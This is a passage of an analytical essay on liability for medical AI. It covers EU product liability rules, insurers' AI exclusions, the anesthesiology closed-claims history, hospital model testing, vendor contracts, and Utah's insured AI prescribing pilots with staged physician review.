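In 2024 the EU adopted a revised Product Liability Directive, which the European Commission had proposed in 2022 to help people injured by modern products and AI. The directive counts software, including AI, as a product, while American courts are still deciding that question case by case. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the developer was careless.

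The directive also makes that easier to prove. If a claimant makes a plausible case, a court can order the developer to disclose evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the developer refuses. A court can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the defect or link is likely. The developer may then try to rebut the presumption. The developer's contract with a hospital can't limit its liability to the patient.

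In an EU country, the teacher could therefore ask for the scribe's logs and test results without first explaining how the model works. She would still have to convince a court that a scribe that comes with instructions to review every draft is less safe than people are entitled to expect. The directive covers only products that reach the market after the new rules begin to apply, so an injury from an older scribe would fall under the previous law.

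The Commission's other proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people suing on the basis of fault. The Commission thought national fault-based rules were poorly suited to harm from AI, but has since withdrawn the proposal. Berz points out that even this directive rested on the assumption that a doctor who acts on AI advice creates no special difficulty for negligence law. She disagrees with that assumption, because software can rely on misleading patterns that no doctor could be expected to detect.

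Claims against European doctors therefore still depend on national negligence law. English courts, which are outside the EU, sometimes used to require a hospital with superior knowledge to disprove negligence, but they have since pulled back from this, and the patient must prove both breach and causation. An EU patient in the teacher's position may soon find it easier to sue the scribe's developer than the doctor who signed the note, whereas in the United States the doctor is usually easier to sue.

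## Do insurers and hospitals turn liability into safer deployment?

If the threat of lawsuits makes AI safer, it probably does so mainly through insurers and hospitals. In the United States, the doctor who signs a faulty note is usually the easiest person to sue, but the doctor's insurer usually pays, and the clinic or hospital usually chose the software. Insurers and hospitals also deal with far more patients than any one doctor, so they can notice a risk that a doctor might not meet in a whole career.

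### What insurers will and won't cover

In December 2023, malpractice insurers had not yet revised their policies for AI, so an ordinary policy might still cover a software mistake that a person could also make, according to Covington's *AI Brings New Insurance Concerns for Healthcare Providers* (2023). The law firm noted that insurers often respond to a new risk by excluding it or covering only a small amount.

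Nearly two years later, The Doctors Company, the country's largest physician-owned malpractice insurer, had no AI exclusion. The company's Deepika Srivastava told Medical Economics (2025) that it would still defend a physician if AI played a role in a claim, and would "potentially indemnify" the physician. That commits the company to paying for lawyers and experts, but only potentially to paying the settlement or award, which is the larger sum. Its underwriters were also reviewing the policy wording.

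Her advice to doctors suggests what worries an insurer. She told Physicians Practice that the company's first recommendation is to get patients' informed consent to the use of AI and to let them decline. This is good practice and protects doctors from suits over secret recording, which cost little to bring, but it doesn't make a draft more accurate. She also tells doctors to review their notes, but an insurer has most reason to press for precautions that prevent claims, and very few injuries lead to a claim.

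General liability insurance has changed faster. It covers a business for events such as a visitor falling on the stairs, and it usually leaves professional mistakes to a separate malpractice policy. The law firm Fenwick reports that the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard forms for the industry, introduced an exclusion for generative AI in January 2026. An insurer that adds the form, numbered CG 40 47, no longer pays for bodily injury or property damage from generative AI. According to Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, the definition covers any model that learns from data and can create content or responses. An ambient scribe clearly fits this definition. A program that turns laboratory results into a sepsis score may not, though an insurer could argue that a score is a response.

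The form is optional. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reported in July that nobody would know how widely insurers were using such exclusions until policies came up for renewal.

The exclusion could leave some claims against hospitals uninsured. To avoid the extra hurdles of a malpractice claim, an injured patient may argue that choosing and maintaining an AI scribe is administrative work. If she wins that argument, the hospital's malpractice insurer may refuse to pay because the claim doesn't concern professional care, and its general insurer may refuse because the scribe is generative AI. A large hospital could pay the award from its own funds, but a small clinic might not be able to.

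According to The Legal Intelligencer's *The Continued Rise of Generative AI Exclusions in Commercial Insurance Policies* (2026), some insurers of other professions have gone further and exclude or cap claims related to AI. Even without an exclusion, an insurer may argue that a professional who relied on unchecked AI output never rendered a "professional service". The article is about law firms, but a malpractice insurer could try the same argument against a doctor who signed a note in nine seconds. Broad exclusions can also cover much more than careless use. United Policyholders' *Policyholders Should Negotiate to Limit AI Exclusions at Renewal* gives the hypothetical example of an insurer that refuses a malpractice claim because the firm had used AI in its marketing materials.

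In theory, doctors should be more careful if insurers refuse to cover careless use, because they would bear the whole loss. But so few injured patients receive payment that even an uninsured doctor saves only about 28 cents on average by reading a draft that takes $6 of time to read. The exclusion would mostly hurt the rare patient who wins a case against a doctor who can't pay.

### What a discount could buy

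An insurer could instead reward careful doctors with lower premiums. The discount depends on how much the insurer would otherwise have paid out, which is very little.

The average physician in the UC Davis pilot produced about 1,460 AI drafts a year. On the running example's figures, if that physician read none of them, about one patient every ten years would suffer a $500,000 injury. About 1.1% of such injuries lead to payment, so the insurer's expected cost is roughly $540 a year. Reading every draft would cut that cost by three-quarters, so the insurer could offer a discount of about $400 without losing money. But the reading would take almost $8,800 worth of the physician's time. Even at the highest claim rate considered earlier, which the researchers who reported it thought was too high, the discount could be only about $3,500.

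Even if an insurer perfectly matches premiums to each doctor's record, this can't fix the problem, because the insurer doesn't pay for patients who never claim.

Insurers have a better reason to work on the software. If an insurer covering 10,000 doctors who sign drafts unread could get the vendors to halve the harm, it would save about $2.7 million a year. That is enough to test the main scribes every year and refuse to cover the worst. But rival insurers' customers would benefit from the better software too, so an insurer might reasonably wait for another to pay for the testing.

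### The anesthesiology precedent

Anesthesiology is the most hopeful example of insurers' records improving care. In the early 1980s, anesthesiologists paid some of the highest malpractice premiums in American medicine. In the mid-1980s, their professional society began sending anesthesiologists to insurers' offices to read the files of closed claims and record on a standard form what had gone wrong.

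By 1990 the Closed Claims Project had analyzed 1,541 claim files. About a third of the injuries came from breathing problems, such as a tube placed in the esophagus instead of the windpipe, and most of those patients died or suffered brain damage. The reviewers thought better monitoring would have prevented nearly three-quarters of these injuries. The pulse oximeter, which measures oxygen in the blood through a fingertip, and the capnograph, which measures carbon dioxide in the breath, can detect such problems within minutes. Some insurers lowered premiums for anesthesiologists who used them, and both devices became standard.

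Insurers deserve only part of the credit for safer anesthesia. Harvard's teaching hospitals adopted monitoring rules in 1985 and the American Society of Anesthesiologists followed in 1986, years before that analysis appeared. Harvard's rules grew partly out of accidents that had cost the hospitals' shared insurer money, but researchers had been studying near misses in operating rooms since the 1970s without using claims.

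It is also uncertain how much the monitors themselves helped. In 2006 the project's own researchers reviewed claims for injuries from 1975 to 2000. The share that involved death or permanent brain damage fell steadily, and the fall did not speed up when the monitors spread in the late 1980s. A trial of about 20,000 surgical patients, published in 1993, found that pulse oximetry caught far more episodes of low oxygen but did not significantly reduce complications or deaths. Anesthesia did become much safer over these decades, but better drugs, machines and training probably account for much of the improvement.

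The insurers helped most by supplying claim files, which let the profession see a pattern that no single hospital could. Claims involving AI scribes will accumulate much more slowly. When a healthy patient dies during a hernia operation, the family asks questions, but a patient harmed by a word missing from a note may never suspect anything. At the New York claim rate, it would take about 2 billion unread drafts to produce 1,541 claims over avoidable injuries. That is roughly two years of visits to all the doctors' offices in the country, and it assumes that all the insurers pooled their files and recorded whether software had drafted the note. Learning from claim files suits image-reading software better, because the scan and the software's flag both stay on record and the injury is often severe.

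### Do hospitals test the AI they buy?

Hospitals can test software on their own patients without waiting for malpractice claims. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers tested a widely used sepsis warning this way and found that it missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis, even though it raised alerts on 18% of all hospitalized patients.

In *Health Affairs* in January 2025, Paige Nong and colleagues reported that about 65% of hospitals in a 2023 national survey used predictive models, which estimate, for example, a patient's risk of sepsis or readmission. Of those hospitals, 61% had tested the models for accuracy on their own patients and 44% had tested them for bias. In federal figures for 2024, about four in five hospitals that used such models tested them for accuracy, and a similar share monitored them after introduction. Hospitals reported all these figures themselves,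 and a hospital could answer yes after one quick check.

The survey counted tests but not the reasons for them, so it can't show whether fear of liability prompted them. Hospitals with higher operating margins, and those that had built their own models, were more likely to test. A poor hospital that buys a model faces much the same law as a rich one that builds its own, so money and expertise seem to matter more than liability. But richer hospitals also have more to lose in a suit, so the pattern doesn't rule liability out.

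These surveys also didn't cover audits of AI-drafted notes, and some hospitals, such as UCSF's, have no way to tell whether a doctor read a note before signing it. A hospital worried about lawsuits might prefer not to know, because an audit that found many unread notes would give a patient's lawyer good evidence.

### Vendor contracts and the argument over agents

A hospital can also use its contract to shift some of the loss to the vendor. David Simon, a law professor at Northeastern, advises practices to ask a manufacturer how it validated a product, how the product reached the market, and whether the company will pay for the physician's defense if something goes wrong.

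A vendor's promise to cover a hospital's losses may be worth much less than it appears. Suppose a hospital pays a hypothetical $300 a month for each of 140 doctors, or about $500,000 a year, and the contract limits the vendor's payments to one year's fees. That would cover one $500,000 award. A two-doctor clinic with the same clause would have a limit of $7,200, which would not pay for much of a legal defense. The vendor might also exclude injuries that happen because the doctor didn't review the draft, which would let it refuse to pay in most of the cases that matter.

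A more generous promise need not cost the vendor much. In the running example, if those 140 doctors signed 200,000 drafts a year unread, the expected payments for all the resulting injuries would be about $75,000 a year, or 15% of the fees. If a vendor refused to make the promise, a hospital could take that as a sign that the vendor might expect more injuries than it admitted. But the vendor might also fear one enormous verdict, or be unable to find an insurer to cover the promise.

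Hospitals and developers are now arguing about AI agents, which carry out a series of steps without anyone's signature, such as reading a record, ordering a test and writing to the patient. Brian Anderson heads the Coalition for Health AI, whose members include hospitals and technology companies. Tanner (2026) reports in *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* that Anderson described a standoff between health systems and the leading AI developers over "who's going to be responsible and control the agents."

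Anderson's pairing of responsibility with control makes economic sense. A developer that can change its model overnight can prevent the errors a new version introduces at the lowest cost. The hospital decides which records the agent can open and which orders it can place, so it can prevent errors caused by too much access at the lowest cost. A contract that gave one party all the control and the other all the liability would give neither a good reason to prevent either kind of error.

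The standoff is some evidence that hospitals respond to liability. Anderson says that health systems are deeply concerned about agents in high-risk uses, and that the hospital is currently the responsible party when something goes wrong. But one fear he described was that agents would act outside the hospital's protected systems and expose private records. As in the suits over recordings, a privacy breach is easy to discover and affects many patients at once. Liability may therefore be better at stopping a hospital from using an agent at all than at getting it to check whether the agent's medical decisions are right.

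### Insured software in Utah

Utah's pilots test a different arrangement, in which the company that makes the software is also responsible for the prescription. Besides Doctronic, Legion and Nolla, the state has approved August AI for refills and Expect Fitness for physical therapy exercises. Two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have joined, according to *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026).

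Before enrolling patients, a company in the program must either self-insure or hold malpractice insurance that explicitly covers care its AI initiates, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Applicants submit their insurance policy along with a product demonstration, according to the office's *Regulatory Relief Process*. Doctronic's original agreement, signed in October 2025, contains no insurance clause, so the state seems to have adopted this rule later. Doctronic had already bought a policy, which it described to Fortune (2026) as unique.

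For a time, Doctronic's terms of service could have limited what that policy paid to patients. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) found that they stated the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". The terms also denied that the service created a doctor–patient relationship, and they limited damages to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. A liability insurer pays only what its customer owes, so if a court had enforced the limit, a patient with $500,000 of harm could have collected $200. The office proposed removing the malpractice clause and lifting the limit for renewals. Nolla must show the state its terms before it starts.

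Most of the visible safety changes came from clinicians and state officials. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend Doctronic's pilot. The state refused because physicians were still reviewing every prescription renewal (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). But it later removed flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, from the pilot's drug list.

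The board's chair, Alan Smith, had pointed out to Perrone that the list included blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. The state's May memorandum proposed that the software ask patients about bleeding before each refill of these drugs and send any who report it to a physician. Patients would also need to see a physician at about 90 days and have current laboratory results on file.

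The office was less strict about medical records. Doctronic checks a national network that shows which drugs pharmacies have dispensed, but not kidney tests or recent diagnoses. The office admitted that the missing information matters most in chronic illness, which the pilot covers. It still recommended only encouraging patients to share their records, partly because pharmacists and covering doctors often renew prescriptions with no more information and about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. These documents contain no mention of an insurer prompting any change to the pilot.

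### Loosening review in stages

The main control on these companies is the review schedule. Bruce reports that for Nolla's acne prescriptions, a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. According to the state's FAQ, two physicians must approve each prescription in the first stage.

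| Pilot | Physicians review before the pharmacy gets it | Physicians review all afterward | Later checks | Agreement with physicians needed to advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | First 250 prescriptions in each drug group | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% a month | No figure in its agreement |
| Legion | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Monthly random sample | Over 98%, then over 99% |
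| Nolla | First 100 patients | Up to the 500th patient | Weekly sample | At least 95% |

Doctronic's first stage originally ended after 250 patients. Under the revised rule, each group of drugs has to reach 250 prescriptions separately, and the state must approve its move to the next stage. The published drug list has at least nine classes. If those are the groups, Doctronic needs at least 2,250 prescriptions before every group can advance. Its AI completed fewer than 600 in the first nine months, so at that pace the first stage would take nearly three years.

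The agreement figures matter more than the number of patients. If Nolla's software treated 100 patients without a serious mistake, its true rate of serious mistakes could still be as high as 3%, and even 500 such cases would rule out only rates above about 0.6%. No stage is long enough to detect an injury that happens once in 15,000 prescriptions. Physicians who review each decision can catch errors that would rarely hurt anyone, so a small pilot can still provide useful information.

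Doctronic might not pass the newer tests. In the first five months, reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of its recommendations to renew, although a second physician often sided with the software. The company has advertised a 99.2% match with clinicians, but that figure comes from its own study of treatment plans in 500 urgent-care telehealth visits. An insurer that used it to set a premium for renewals would be relying on results from a different task.

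After three months, Utah had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the state Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic itself rated the risk in cases where its software and the supervising clinicians disagreed, using a published scale, and gave the state ratings that ranged from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk". An outside team that tried to break the system found weaknesses that a determined user might exploit. The office did not yet have robust evidence that the service improved anyone's health.

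### Does an insured developer have a stronger incentive?

A developer in Doctronic's position has a stronger reason to prevent errors than a doctor who signs drafts. It can fix a mistake for all patients at once. It also sees every decision, since it has promised to log them. It employs the physicians, so it can't easily blame an independent doctor. Its patients know from the start that software handled their request, which may make them more likely to complain.

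The difference in money is still modest. Suppose Doctronic renewed a million prescriptions a year, and that renewals injured patients as often as unread drafts do in the running example, an invented rate that may be far too high. The harm would total about $33 million a year. At the New York claim rate, about one patient a year would file a claim, and expected payments would be about $370,000, or 37 cents per renewal. This is about 9% of the $4 price, enough for a company to care about, whereas the doctor who bears 5% of each payment stands to lose about 2 cents per unread draft. But the developer, like the hospital, would save only about $1 for every $90 of harm it prevented.

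Insurance reduces the incentive further unless the insurer adjusts the premium to the company's record. That should be easier than with doctors, since one claim a year is enough to reveal a bad record within a decade and the insurer could ask for the logs. At first, however, the insurer has little data. According to Stanford Law School's summary of her Marketplace interview, Michelle Mello said there was no evidence of many such claims "percolating."

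A company that insures itself may have too little money to pay for the harm it causes, a problem economists call being judgment-proof. A start-up with $2 million in the bank can lose only $2 million, so it has no financial reason to prevent harm beyond that, and its patients can't collect more. The state's FAQ doesn't give a minimum amount for a company that insures itself.

The state's schedule gives the company a much larger incentive than malpractice claims do. If a physician takes two minutes to review a renewal, the time costs $6 at the rate used earlier, more than the $4 the patient pays. Doctronic presumably loses money on each renewal until the state lets it end this review. Ending it would save about $6 million per million renewals, roughly 16 times the expected malpractice payments. In pilots like Nolla's, a severe injury immediately brings back full physician review, so the company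 has good reason to avoid such injuries even if patients never sue.

The same incentive could tempt a company to hide disagreements or choose reviewers who rarely object. The state has some protection against this because it publishes the agreements, checks the key figures itself and has outside organizations examine the decision logs. It can also end a pilot at any time.

Every prescription still goes out under a physician's name and license, so that, in the state's words, there is "an accountable practitioner behind every order." In the last stage of Doctronic's schedule, that physician won't have seen most of the orders. The state says in its FAQ that licensing standards for these professionals are "untouched." That is hard to reconcile with Doctronic's agreement, in which the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy promises not to discipline a physician merely for being the named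 prescriber. A patient could still sue that physician, who would look very much like a liability sink, though the physician's employer would normally have to pay.

Other states may copy the insurance requirement without the rest. The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill from a think tank that favors medical AI, would license AI systems as a new kind of health provider. The operator would need a bond and coverage equivalent to malpractice insurance. Perrone reports that lawmakers in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere have introduced bills to license AI medical services, many of them based on the institute's template. Insurance would make it more likely that a patient who wins a case gets paid. But if a state required insurance without the staged review, a company like Doctronic would have 37 cents per renewal at stake instead of $6.
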